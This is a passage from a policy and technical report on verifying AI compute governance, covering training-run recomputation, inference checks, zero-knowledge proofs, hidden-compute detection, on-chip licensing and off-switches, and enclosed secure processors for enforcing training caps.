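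The verifier therefore has to accept a recomputed checkpoint W′ that is close enough to the declared checkpoint W:

‖W − W′‖ < ε.

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, and ε is the tolerance. If ε is too small, honest developers fail the check. If it is too large, a developer can shift the weights slightly in a chosen direction in every segment. Each check starts from the developer's own checkpoint, so it measures only the shift from one segment, but the shifts can accumulate over the run. Over 10,000 segments, random errors partly cancel out and add up to roughly 100 times the error in one segment, whereas deliberate shifts in one direction could add up to 10,000 times the shift in one segment. This estimate ignores how training itself amplifies or dampens small changes. Nobody knows how much forbidden training a developer could hide this way at frontier scale.

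The best remedy would be to remove the differences. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang reported in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that fixing the order of operations made training exactly repeatable and slowed it by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. They tested a model with 7 billion parameters on a single server with eight H100s. Developers of larger models often also split individual layers between chips, which must then exchange results. Existing software that makes these exchanges repeatable cuts network speed by 64 to 89 per cent, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose new software for this case. The verifier would also need the same kind of chips as the developer, or a way to reproduce their rounding exactly.

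### Forged training records

The idea of recomputing segments came from proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 so that a model's owner could prove that a rival had stolen it. They reasoned that only the person who trained the model would have a plausible record of how its weights developed. They chose which segments to recompute by a rule of thumb. Later researchers constructed false records that passed the checks, and the methods that followed also lack a security proof.

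Forged training records are a bigger threat in compute governance than in cases of model theft. A thief has only the finished weights and wants to spend less than the cost of training, whereas a developer hiding a forbidden run can start from the true record and might be willing to pay for the run twice. Shavit therefore sets a stricter requirement, "proof-of-training-transcript", under which a convincing false record must be too expensive for even this developer to make.

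Some forgeries are easy to prevent. A developer could claim that the weights an inspector found were a random starting point from before any training, or it could present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. A rule that every run must generate its initial weights from a short seed with a standard program would expose both tricks. A second rule could require the developer to register the hash of its data and settings before training, when it doesn't yet know which weights the chips will save and so cannot design a false record to match them.

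This second defence does not suit reinforcement learning, because the model's attempts at tasks do not exist before training. This is a serious gap because generating those attempts can take a lot of compute. Verifiers could add secret tests, much as the IAEA keeps some of its detection methods confidential. A cheating developer would then have to commit to its forgery without knowing how the verifier will examine it. Secret tests can deter cheating, but they do not measure how often it would succeed.

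In another approach, often called verifiable training, several parties repeat the whole run. If their results differ, they compare hashes from the halfway point, then from the middle of the half that contains the disagreement, and so on. In a run of a million steps, about 20 comparisons are enough to find the first step on which they differ, and a referee has to recompute only that step. According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, the method works as long as one party is honest. It can work for people who rent computing power from strangers, but it is poorly suited to frontier training because it at least doubles the cost and the second party needs the developer's data.

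### Checking a deployed model's answers

Inference is easier to check than training because a verifier can test one answer at a time. Customers have a commercial reason to check, since a provider can save money by secretly serving a smaller model or rounding its weights more coarsely. An inspector can use the same check to find out whether the chips a developer declared as serving users produced the answers in its records.

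Karvonen and colleagues developed a check called Token-DiFR. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software typically adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. If the provider reveals the seed for its random numbers, the verifier can work out which token the declared model should have chosen. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model in one pass, which is often three to five times faster than generating the answer again, and compares the tokens. When the provider is honest, more than 98 per cent of the tokens match exactly. Where they differ, the verifier measures how far the provider's token scored below the expected one.

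In tests, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish the declared model almost perfectly from a copy with weights rounded to 4 bits. Subtler changes were harder to detect. The check did not reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness of answers from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model when honest providers could use either of two chip types.

Other methods compare compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. Karvonen and colleagues' version detects 4-bit rounding from just two tokens. However, a valid fingerprint doesn't prove that the model chose the text, because a provider could write any text, run it through the declared model afterwards and submit the resulting fingerprint. Researchers also disagree about the sensitivity of TOPLOC, an earlier fingerprint method. *From Models to Services* (2026) says it can detect changes in a model's precision, while Karvonen and colleagues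 say it misses small ones, such as coarser rounding.

All these methods need the provider's help. *From Models to Services* identifies only one way for customers to check a provider's honesty on their own, which is to compare a sample of the provider's answers with answers from the genuine model. With about ten answers per prompt, this comparison detected a typical distortion 77 per cent of the time. The customer needs the genuine model's weights, so the method cannot establish which closed model is answering.

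Inference checks rank as a prototype on the readiness scale, though they are close to a pilot for open-weight models because Karvonen and colleagues have published working software and tried it on companies that serve Llama 3.1. Checking closed models would first require building a trusted cluster to hold the weights. The checks should work against companies that try to evade them, and even against a state if it lets the verifier sample answers at random from a complete record. They show that the answers came from the declared model, but not that the state's chips did nothing else.

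### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would make the trusted cluster unnecessary. It lets a verifier check that a calculation is correct without seeing the secret numbers in it. The developer first commits to the weights by publishing a short fingerprint of them, so it cannot change them later. It then writes the calculation as a list of equations between whole numbers. Running a model with billions of parameters produces too many equations to check one by one, so the proof system combines them.

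A proof of what a model computed can rely on a fact about polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1. Two different polynomials of degree two can have the same value for at most two choices of x. A developer making a false claim has to present a polynomial that differs from the true one. If the verifier picks x at random from about two billion numbers, the false polynomial passes the check with a probability of at most one in a billion. Real systems choose from much larger ranges. A series of these checks can verify a sum of a billion terms in 30 rounds, because each round halves the number of terms left. Other techniques hide the model's weights and let the developer generate the random values of x from a hash, which produces a proof file that anyone can check later.

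A proof is quick to check but slow to produce, because AI chips are built for short, approximate numbers, while proofs need exact arithmetic and must cover every intermediate result. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-parameter model used 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total, which fitted on one chip only because the software handled one layer at a time.

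| System | Model | What it proves | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 minutes | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion parameters, 16 billion in use per token | Passes over 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | About 9 seconds each | Yes |
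| VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion parameters | One fine-tuning step that changes a small added set of weights | 2 to 4 minutes | Yes |
| Kaizen | A small image-recognition model | One full training step | About 15 minutes | Yes |

Progress on proving inference has been fast, though the systems ran on different hardware, so their times are only roughly comparable. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) took 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it, at a cost of about 6 cents per 4,096 tokens. Solberg also supplies the figures for FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. By default, FlashProve checks only the one token that follows each stretch of text, while Sable checks a whole answer. But each Sable proof leaks a little information, and about 20,000 of them could reveal a closed model's weights.

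Sable and FlashProve both convert a model to whole-number arithmetic before proving what it computed, because the proofs need exact arithmetic. The proofs therefore cover the converted model rather than the original. With random sampling turned off, Sable's converted model picked the same next token as the original 86 per cent of the time. A provider would have to serve the converted model to its users for the proofs to apply to the outputs they receive.

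*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by leaving the original model in service and proving that a random sample of its calculations is correct, within limits for rounding. The standard setting takes 315 samples per answer and could let a provider skip just under half of the computation undetected. That may be enough to catch a company that serves a cheaper model. An inspector would want a much lower limit, but lowering it to 10 per cent takes 2,073 samples per answer, or about 6.6 times the work.

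Proofs of training are much further from practical use. VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long to prove a training step as to perform it. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can perform 10^25 FLOP in just under three days, but at this ratio it would need about eight years to prove that it had done so. Even this is optimistic, because VeriLoRA covers a light form of fine-tuning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proofs would multiply the compute needed for training by about 500,000, at which ratio the same proof would take about 4,000 years.

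Sampling reduces the cost here too. Proving 300 steps out of a million would add 30 per cent to the cost of the run at the lower ratio, but 150 times the cost of the run at the higher one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think their design would cost far less. The developer publishes hashes of its data, initial weights and model structure before training, and hashes of intermediate results during it. Network taps record hashes of the traffic between servers. When the verifier picks a step, the developer repeats it on ordinary chips and then proves only that randomly chosen numbers from the repeat fit the equations and the earlier hashes.

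The paper estimates that the developer's costs would rise by 2 to 10 per cent, mostly because training must be made repeatable, and that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. The full system's performance has not been measured, and the paper lists 13 open problems. The design does not cover reinforcement learning, training runs spread across several data centres, or models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Leading developers now rely on all three, so the design would cover only part of a typical frontier run even if it worked as planned.

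*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove how well a finished model performs on a test, which takes less computation than proving how it was trained. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how well the model did on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, the main parts of the proof took 131 seconds, regardless of how long training had lasted. This could replace a sealed machine in an audit. It can't enforce a limit on training compute, because the proof would look the same whether the model took 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP to train.

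Recomputing sampled segments of a training run has been prototyped on small models but is still only a design at frontier scale. At that scale, it might work against companies that have a lot to lose if a record turns out to be false. Proving that a record is genuine when a state has the means to forge it remains an open research problem. If training were exactly repeatable, forgers could no longer exploit the tolerances that checks now allow, but nobody has shown that a false record could not produce the same weights as the genuine one.

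### Work that nobody declared

Like attestation, even a perfect proof covers only the work the developer chose to declare. Song points out that a proof shows the provider has a valid record of the calculation, but not which chip performed it. A developer could do its declared work on a hidden cluster, or finish it faster than it admits, and use the spare time on the declared chips for undeclared work.

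A developer can hide a lot of computation by slightly understating how efficiently its software runs. Suppose a developer with 100,000 H100s declares that its software achieves 35 per cent of peak speed when it actually achieves 40 per cent. The difference is 5 × 10^18 operations per second, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in 23 days. The declared run would pass every check, because the developer did carry out all the computation it declared.

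Shavit proposes accounting for all chip time by requiring every hash on a chip to match a declared run, so a hash that matches none is evidence of hidden work. Spreading the hidden work thinly would do little to conceal it. If a forbidden run used every chip for one hour a day over 30 days, each chip would save three hashes on average, and one in 24 hashes would fall within the hidden hour. An inspector who read 100 chips would find about 12 suspicious hashes.

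This works only if the firmware is trustworthy and saves the right part of the memory. Shavit expects that an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat the firmware's protection, and relies on inspectors to notice the damage afterwards. Chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, which leaves no weights to save. Because the firmware cannot reliably identify this work, Shavit would exempt some chips from monitoring, so the guarantee would cover only the rest. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping other computing out of AI data centres, which they think is feasible within one to two years. That would remove the main reason for exemptions, but inspectors would still have to look for undeclared chips in hidden rooms.

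A verifier could also rerun a sample of the declared calculations on identical chips in a trusted cluster and compare the time they take with the time the developer claims. If a job takes 50 minutes on the cluster and the developer claimed an hour, ten minutes are unexplained. But the verifier runs the program it was given, and the developer may have a faster one that produces the same results. Computer scientists have no general way to prove that a program is the fastest possible. Requiring standard software and comparing developers with each other would reduce this problem, but a state with excellent engineers could still keep its improvements secret.

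Under other proposals, a verifier would try to leave a secret training run no memory for its weights and intermediate results. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* lists "memory pinging" as an optional addition to network taps. For example, the verifier could put random data in all the memory that the declared work does not need, then ask at unpredictable moments for a hash of that data combined with a new random number. A chip that had overwritten the data could not calculate the hash.

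The chip could store a copy of the random data elsewhere, so the verifier would need to set a deadline for the reply. Suppose the declared model takes up 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes and random data fills the other 20. The chip can read those 20 gigabytes from its own memory in about 7 milliseconds, while fetching them from the server's main memory at 50 gigabytes per second takes 400 milliseconds. In theory, the verifier could easily set a deadline between the two. But a neighbouring chip could supply the data faster than the main memory, so the verifier would have to test all the chips in a server at once. Calculating the hash also takes time, and frequent checks would slow the declared work.

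Nobody seems to have published a test of this method on a large AI cluster. Even with better engineering, it wouldn't detect a developer secretly using the declared model, because that takes no extra memory for another set of weights. The developer could have the model write training data for a forbidden successor, or use it for an undeclared research project, in the same memory as the permitted work. Only a complete record of what goes in and out, or of how busy the chip is, could reveal this.

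Power measurements could help detect undeclared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares declared work with the current that an H200 draws, and researchers have recorded such a chip training a model when it was supposed to be doing ordinary serving. But an operator could match the expected power reading by running a more efficient program than the one declared and adding hidden work. The *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* still lists as an open question which signals could provide evidence of resource use that an operator cannot fake.

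A cooperative operator can account for its chips with the scheduling logs it already keeps. Checks that could catch a company hiding some of its computation are at the design stage. Hashes, timing and memory tests would each make a large hidden run riskier to attempt, but none could rule one out. Checks that would work against a state are an open research problem. A treaty could tolerate some uncertainty by setting its limits low enough that the unexplained capacity, say 10 per cent of all chip time, would not be enough for a dangerous run.

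## Meters, licences and connection limits built into chips

If every chip kept a count of its own work that its owner could not change, inspectors would have far less unexplained chip time to account for. The chip could also enforce a limit by stopping when the count reached it. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a January 2024 RAND working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, examines this idea. Its aim, according to the subtitle reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, was to find technical solutions that would exempt some chips from American export controls. A chip that limits its own use might be safe to sell to customers whom the controls now exclude. The paper proposes two such limits, an expiring licence to compute and a restriction on which chips can work together.

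### Counters that the operator cannot reset

The H100's performance counters record arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic with other chips. Engineers use them to find out why a program runs slowly, and can reset them at any time. A dishonest operator could therefore run a secret job, reset the counters and report the total for everything else. Ansari considers adapting these counters the cheapest way to meter a chip but the weakest, because the operator can access them through the firmware.

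A secure meter would keep its count where the operator cannot change or reset it. O'Gara and colleagues would allow resets only on approved occasions, such as a licence renewal. Designers still have to choose what to count. Arithmetic operations come closest to the FLOP thresholds in law, but traffic between chips is a better sign that many chips are training one model. According to O'Gara and colleagues, James Petrie chose clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) because they are easy to count and harder to falsify.

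Suppose a chip runs at 1.8 billion cycles per second and, like the H100, performs at most 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Each cycle then represents at most 550,000 operations, and a full day of cycles at most 8.6 × 10^19. The clock also ticks while the chip waits for data, so at 40 per cent utilisation the count would overstate the work by a factor of 2.5. A cycle count is therefore acceptable for enforcing a maximum but a poor basis for checking a declared figure.

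The count also has to survive a power cut. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow to write and wears out, so a chip might save its count only once an hour. An operator who cut the power after 59 minutes of every hour would leave no record. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a capacitor that holds enough charge for one last save, or rounding the count up every time the chip starts. For rare events, such as the use of a licence, the chip could record each one by burning a tiny fuse.

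### A licence that runs out

An offline licence is a short signed file that lets a chip do a certain amount of work. The chip checks the signature against a public key stored in unalterable memory, adds the permitted amount to its allowance and subtracts the work its meter records. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the operator loads another licence. According to Ansari, chips in Kulp and colleagues' version slow to 1 per cent of their normal performance. At that rate, a smuggler with 100,000 expired chips would still have the equivalent of 1,000 licensed ones.

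The signature prevents the operator from writing its own licences. Each licence also names one chip, so the operator cannot use it on others, and carries a number that rises with each new licence, so the chip can reject licences it has already used.

The size of the allowance determines how quickly a regulator can react. A day's allowance for a cluster of 100,000 H100s would be at most 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A regulator that issued licences daily could refuse the second one and keep the cluster below the European threshold of 10^25. With monthly licences, the cluster could reach California's threshold of 10^26 before the first one ran out. Owners could weaken this control by stockpiling licences while they are easy to get. A clock in the chip that keeps the real date would help, because unused licences could then expire.

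Petrie's 2024 design puts the licence check in firmware. The chip must reject altered firmware as well as genuine older versions, which carry the manufacturer's signature but contain no licence check. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Aarne and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends starting with such firmware on chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion.

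### Off-switches spread across the chip

An attacker who defeats the firmware check unlocks the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into a chip, each with its own licence check.

Each block controls an essential piece of the chip's circuitry, such as a switch that sends data left or right. When the chip powers up, every block has an allowance of zero and keeps its circuit off. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner forwards to the licensing authority. The authority signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature. The block checks the signature, raises its allowance and then subtracts one for every operation it lets through. If the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops and the chip no longer produces correct results.

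Each licence works only with the random number the authority issued it for, so nobody can reuse it. The chip needs only the public key to check a signature, so it holds no secret for an attacker to extract. Petrie prefers expiring licences to an "off" signal because a chip in a shielded room would never receive the signal.

The signature check takes up most of each block. A compact circuit for it has about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks therefore need

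10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

which is 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. The arithmetic is correct, although the share of transistors is only a rough guide to the share of the chip's area.

Petrie estimates that each chip must send out about 10 kilobytes of data, which looks too low for this many blocks. At 16 bytes each, 10,000 random numbers come to 160 kilobytes, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would send 16 gigabytes at every renewal. That much data is easy to send, but a data centre that keeps its machines off the internet for security may not want to release gigabytes of random-looking data that could conceal other information.

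The main adversary in Petrie's design is a secret, non-state $1 billion project to unlock at least 10,000 chips. It could use focused ion beams to edit the circuits of finished chips, although most common models are too coarse for the latest chips. Disabling just over half of the blocks on 10,000 chips would take about 50 million edits, and any mistake could ruin a chip. At ten minutes per edit, one machine would need about 950 years.

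The many blocks in Petrie's design, which has not been built, would not protect against an attack that works on all of them. Someone who stole the authority's key could license any chip, and a design flaw or a secret change at the factory could affect every block. Petrie suggests combining several types of block, splitting control of the key among several parties and taking sample chips apart to look for changes. These precautions would also make the blocks harder for a government to defeat, but Petrie describes resistance to governments as the more ambitious goal.

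### Groups of chips that cannot grow

Scher and Thiergart propose using data-centre equipment to limit the connections between groups of chips. In a design called a fixed set, a similar limit is built into the chips. The manufacturer authorises a group of chips to communicate with each other, and each chip checks that the other belongs to the group before they exchange data at high speed. Chips have to use a slow connection to communicate with anything outside the group. In a more flexible design, the adjustable cap, each chip can connect to a limited number of others, and a regulator can change that number later.

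Encryption could enforce the connection limit, since a chip without the right key could not read the group's traffic. Blackwell chips already encrypt the links between them, so part of the necessary hardware is commercially available.

It is less clear how slow the outside connection should be. Ansari describes a proposal, from a BIS request for comment, to keep it below 1 gigabyte per second. At that speed, two groups of chips that each had 800 gigabytes to share after every ten-second step would need more than 13 minutes per exchange, making training about 80 times slower. The limit would have to apply to the group as a whole, because if every chip had its own gigabyte per second, a group of 128 could use all its connections at once and finish in about six seconds.

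Even a limit on the whole group might not stay effective. If the two groups combined their results only once every 500 steps, exchanging them would add 16 per cent to the training time. Combining results this rarely can make training less effective, but researchers are improving the methods quickly. Ansari found no published analysis of which limit would prevent frontier training while still allowing other large computations.

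A fixed set may also be easier to defeat than Petrie's off-switches. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an attacker might need to compromise only a few chips, which could carry the combined results from one group to another. A single compromised chip with a network connection of 50 gigabytes per second could move the 800 gigabytes in 16 seconds. Chips also fail, so honest operators would need someone to authorise each replacement securely.

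### What chips can already do

According to Ansari, Kulp and colleagues base their analysis largely on features of the H100. They think its counters could serve as licence meters if engineers added logic to set a maximum. They compare offline licensing to a product Intel already sells. The H100 also has the fast links that chips in a fixed set need between them, but it has no enforced limit on connections to chips outside the set.

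| Design | Already in commercial chips | Only described |
|---|---|---|
| Metering | Counters that the operator can reset | Counters that withstand the operator |
| Offline licensing | Signature checks on firmware, and paid licences that unlock features | An expiring allowance of computation |
| Fixed set | Fast links within a group, encrypted on Blackwell | A limit on outside connections that the chip enforces |

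Intel On Demand lets customers pay to unlock features already present in a chip. Intel's documentation describes two certificates that a customer can verify, one for the state of the chip's licences and one for its meter. Nvidia already has a way to deliver licences to disconnected data centres, in which customers download the licences and load them onto a local server by hand. Both systems protect a supplier's revenue, so a customer who defeats one only saves a licence fee. Smugglers would have a stronger incentive to defeat an offline licence used for compute governance, because they could gain a training cluster.

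All three mechanisms belong at the design level of the readiness scale. Ansari cites Barnett and colleagues, who rate the readiness of on-chip mechanisms as low because no working prototypes exist. The more favourable assessments are not independent of each other, because Kulp and Petrie both co-wrote O'Gara and colleagues' review.

### Development time and the chips already sold

CNAS estimates that development would take 18 months to 4 years, and Ansari reports that deployment would take a further 4 years. Wide coverage would therefore come five and a half to eight years after leading chip firms started work in earnest.

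Deployment takes so long because chips with the new features have to outnumber those without them. Petrie cites research by Emberson and Owen, who found that the total computing power of Nvidia chips was doubling every 10 months. At that rate, chips sold before the changeover would provide only about 4 per cent of the total four years later. But while the features were being developed, the computing power of chips without them would also keep growing, by a factor of about 3.5 in 18 months or 28 in four years.

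Chips already sold would remain outside the scheme because nobody can add circuits to a finished chip. Nvidia could offer a firmware update with a licence check, but owners would have little reason to install it, and their old firmware would keep working. Refusing further updates and support to owners who don't install it would put pressure on a large cloud company, but probably not on a smuggler.

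Even a small share of the world's chips could be enough for a dangerous training run. A cluster of 100,000 old H100s could pass the European threshold in three days, even if newer chips had limits built in. Governments would have to register and inspect the old chips or buy them back. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips last around three years, but owners who could not get unrestricted replacements would have a reason to keep theirs longer.

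### The dispute over kill switches

In the summer of 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the agency demanded documents about an alleged backdoor that could shut the chip down remotely. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, repeated the company's denial in a blog post in early August, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

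Reber's post, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, also argues that nobody should build such features. It objects to controls that could disable chips "without user knowledge and consent", and notes that Nvidia's products are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. It says a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" (quoted in GamingOnLinux, *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs*, 2025). Nvidia prefers software tools that the user controls.

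Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s that let government agencies listen to calls. It was never widely used, partly because of privacy concerns and partly because of technical weaknesses.

CNAS, which supports on-chip governance, replies that it requires neither secret monitoring nor insecure backdoors. Buyers would know about the licence in advance, and the rules would mainly cover AI chips in data centres, which leaves out most medical scanners. O'Gara and colleagues suggest publishing the mechanism's design so that chip owners can see what it does. Such disclosure answers the objection about secrecy, but the authority that issues the licences could still shut down a data centre by declining to renew them.

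Hackers could use a stolen signing key to unlock chips, but not to disable them. To disable chips, they could destroy every copy of the key or cut off the licensing service until existing licences ran out. Petrie recommends backup keys and licences that last for days, so that operators have time to find another way to renew them. Longer licences make an attack on the service less harmful, but they also give a cheating developer more time.

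Several governments could share control of the licences, but they would have to decide how many of them must approve each renewal. If all must approve, any one government can shut down all the others' chips. If a majority is enough, an outvoted government can lose the use of its own data centres. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail, and rates remote disabling as politically speculative because of sovereignty concerns.

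American legislators have moved away from the idea. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* reports that in 2025 a lawmaker proposed requiring both location checks and restrictions on starting up the chip. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft bill, apparently the Chip Security Act, that avoids any suggestion of mandatory kill switches and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. This clause might prohibit licences that lapse automatically but still allow an authority to refuse renewal after a hearing. Congress may have changed the wording in the version it attached to the defence bill.

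### Engineering, research and politics

Much of the remaining work is engineering. Chip designers know how to check a signed licence and how to build a counter that keeps its value through a power cut and cannot be reset by ordinary software. They could also fit Petrie's blocks into a chip's layout, though a faulty block could stop a legitimate customer's work. With enough money, engineers could list the parts of a metering or licensing system and explain why bypassing it on thousands of chips would cost a commercial evader more than it was worth.

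All three designs still need research before they could withstand a government that has the chips in its own laboratories. Baker and colleagues interviewed a hardware expert who said security researchers had broken every hardware security module they got hold of. These modules are much simpler than an AI chip. Research is also needed to find a connection limit that still works as training methods improve. Better protection against tampering would not solve that problem.

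One political obstacle is that chip makers may oppose tighter security. Baker and colleagues point out that it can mean delaying or redesigning the whole AI chip, which reduces sales. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would give chip makers an incentive to accept it by tightening export controls only for less secure chips. CNAS similarly proposes promising export markets to firms that add the required features. But foreign buyers would also have to accept the chips, and the Chinese government's questions about the H20 suggest that it might not.

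CNAS also proposes a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of today's AI chips. The prize would not require a new chip or an international agreement, and it would show how much protection a firmware licence could offer now.

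## Enclosed processors that enforce agreed rules

A meter or licence circuit enforces only the kind of rule its designers built into the chip. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would instead run a program that governments could update together. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed placing a small secure processor between each AI chip and everything it connects to. The processor would check the instructions and data going in and the results coming out, and block anything that broke the rules. An enclosure around both would detect intrusion and, if necessary, permanently disable the chip.

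The operator's secrets could stay inside the enclosed processor, and a regulator would need only a signed statement, for example that a certain model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned a three-part study of the idea, dated April 2025.

### A training cap, from vote to refusal

Suppose five governments agree to cap training at 10^26 FLOP, and any three of them can change the rules. Engineers write the cap as a program and publish the source code. Each government that approves signs a hash of the program with its own secret key. A secure processor installs the program only if it has valid signatures from at least three of the five governments.

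Operators could refuse to install an update they disliked, so each chip would also need a new licence every few months. The licence would specify the oldest version of the rules that the chip may run. With three-month licences, an operator could delay a new cap by at most three months.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the second part of the ARIA study, explains how the counting would work. Before training, the operator switches every chip off and on to clear its memory, and each secure processor sets its count to zero. When a chip sends data to another, its processor attaches a log of every chip whose work could have influenced the data, with the number of operations each has performed. The receiving chip's processor adds any chips missing from its own log. If both logs list a chip, it keeps the higher count.

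The log lists chips separately because results travel back and forth, so a single running total would count some operations twice. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, A would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so the log for 100,000 chips would take up about 2.8 megabytes, a tiny amount compared with the data those chips exchange during training.

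After 29 days at 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s would each have performed about 10^21 operations, and the logged total would reach 10^26. The secure processors would then block the chips from combining any more results, which would stop training.

A developer might try to evade the cap by saving the weights, restarting the chips and loading the weights again as if they were ordinary data. The secure processors would therefore sign a log of everything that leaves the cluster, so that an honest developer could reload a saved model along with its count. Large amounts of data without a log could enter only after an auditor confirmed that people had produced them, or after being held outside the cluster for, say, three months. A developer who wanted to reach 10^27 FLOP by reloading unlogged weights would then need ten runs with nine waits between them, adding 27 months to the training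 time.

The result could still differ from the legal figure. The log tracks only data that chips send on, so it can miss compute used on failed attempts whose results are never sent on. The European Commission, however, counts the compute used for discarded samples.

### How far each part has got

The ratings below start from the range of TRL 2 to TRL 6 in the 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* and take later work into account. They apply to cases where the adversary is a commercial evader.

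| Part | What exists | What is missing | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure processor | Open-source security processors such as OpenTitan and Caliptra | A version fast enough to recheck an AI chip's work | Prototype for simple rules |
| Link to the AI chip | Network cards that encrypt 100 gigabytes per second | Coverage of the faster links between neighbouring chips | Design |
| Enclosure | Certified enclosures for security modules | Independent tests on AI chips | Design, though developers claim prototypes |
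| Response to tampering | Modules that erase their keys | A reliable way to disable an AI chip | Design |
| Voting on rules | Signature checks on ordinary firmware | Software for several voters, and agreement on who votes | Design |
| Rule programs | A method for counting FLOP | Programs that recognise other forbidden work | Design for the cap, open research problem for many other rules |

Checking signatures and adding up counts takes little computing power. But the secure processor should also repeat some of the AI chip's calculations, in case the chip reports them falsely. *Technical Options* suggests making the secure processor about as powerful as one of the 192 main computing units in a Blackwell chip, and allows 10 to 40 person-years for the design. Nvidia's chips already contain 10 to 40 small management processors, and Nvidia could turn one of these into a secure processor with a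 firmware update, but outsiders would find it harder to audit than a separate open-source chip.

The link is difficult because AI chips move data so fast. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring chips and 128 with the rest of the server. Encrypting the traffic between neighbouring chips would take the equivalent of about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power, and encrypting the memory traffic about 11 per cent.

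*Technical Options* recommends putting the secure processor in the network card that connects servers, because other companies can replace that card without redesigning the AI chip. But chips in the same rack mostly communicate over separate, faster links. In a rack of 72 chips, the card could monitor the traffic leaving the group but not the traffic between chips. It could read the chips' memory to compensate, though a skilled attacker might fake those readings. Ansari calls it an open engineering question how much performance would drop if all of a chip's traffic passed through one processor.

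Enclosures usually detect intrusion with a mesh of fine conductors. Drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties. The mesh must not trap heat. Petrie and colleagues calculated that even a copper wall 2 centimetres thick would be 42°C hotter on the inside than on the outside if it had to conduct 700 watts of heat from a chip. A B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts. Liquid cooling could help, but the pipes need openings in the enclosure, which must also be protected.

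Repairs are another difficulty. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware faults caused 78 per cent of the unexpected ones. If each enclosure holds one chip, staff can replace it as they do today. If it holds a whole rack, they have to either open it or install spare chips in advance and leave the broken ones inside.

When the enclosure detects an intrusion, capacitors could disable the chip by sending a destructive voltage through it, or millions of tiny antifuses, which make a permanent connection when triggered, could leave its circuits unusable. The memo also mentions nanothermite, which would burn the chip. A battery has to power the sensors during transport and power cuts, and if it runs out, the chip may destroy itself. If one enclosure in 1,000 gave a false alarm each year, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose 100 a year, worth about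 $3 million at $30,000 each. An attacker who could set off the alarms remotely might ruin the whole cluster. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first part of the ARIA study, therefore proposes keeping the sensors and the disabling mechanism separate from the secure processor, so that no remote command can reach them.

### Prototypes and funding since 2024

In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that a proof of concept was under way, using off-the-shelf components that cost less than $5,000 per unit. It was meant as a starting point for other researchers, not a fully secure device. By April 2025 there was a prototype that took detailed measurements of a chip's power, which is much easier than controlling all the data that enters and leaves the chip.

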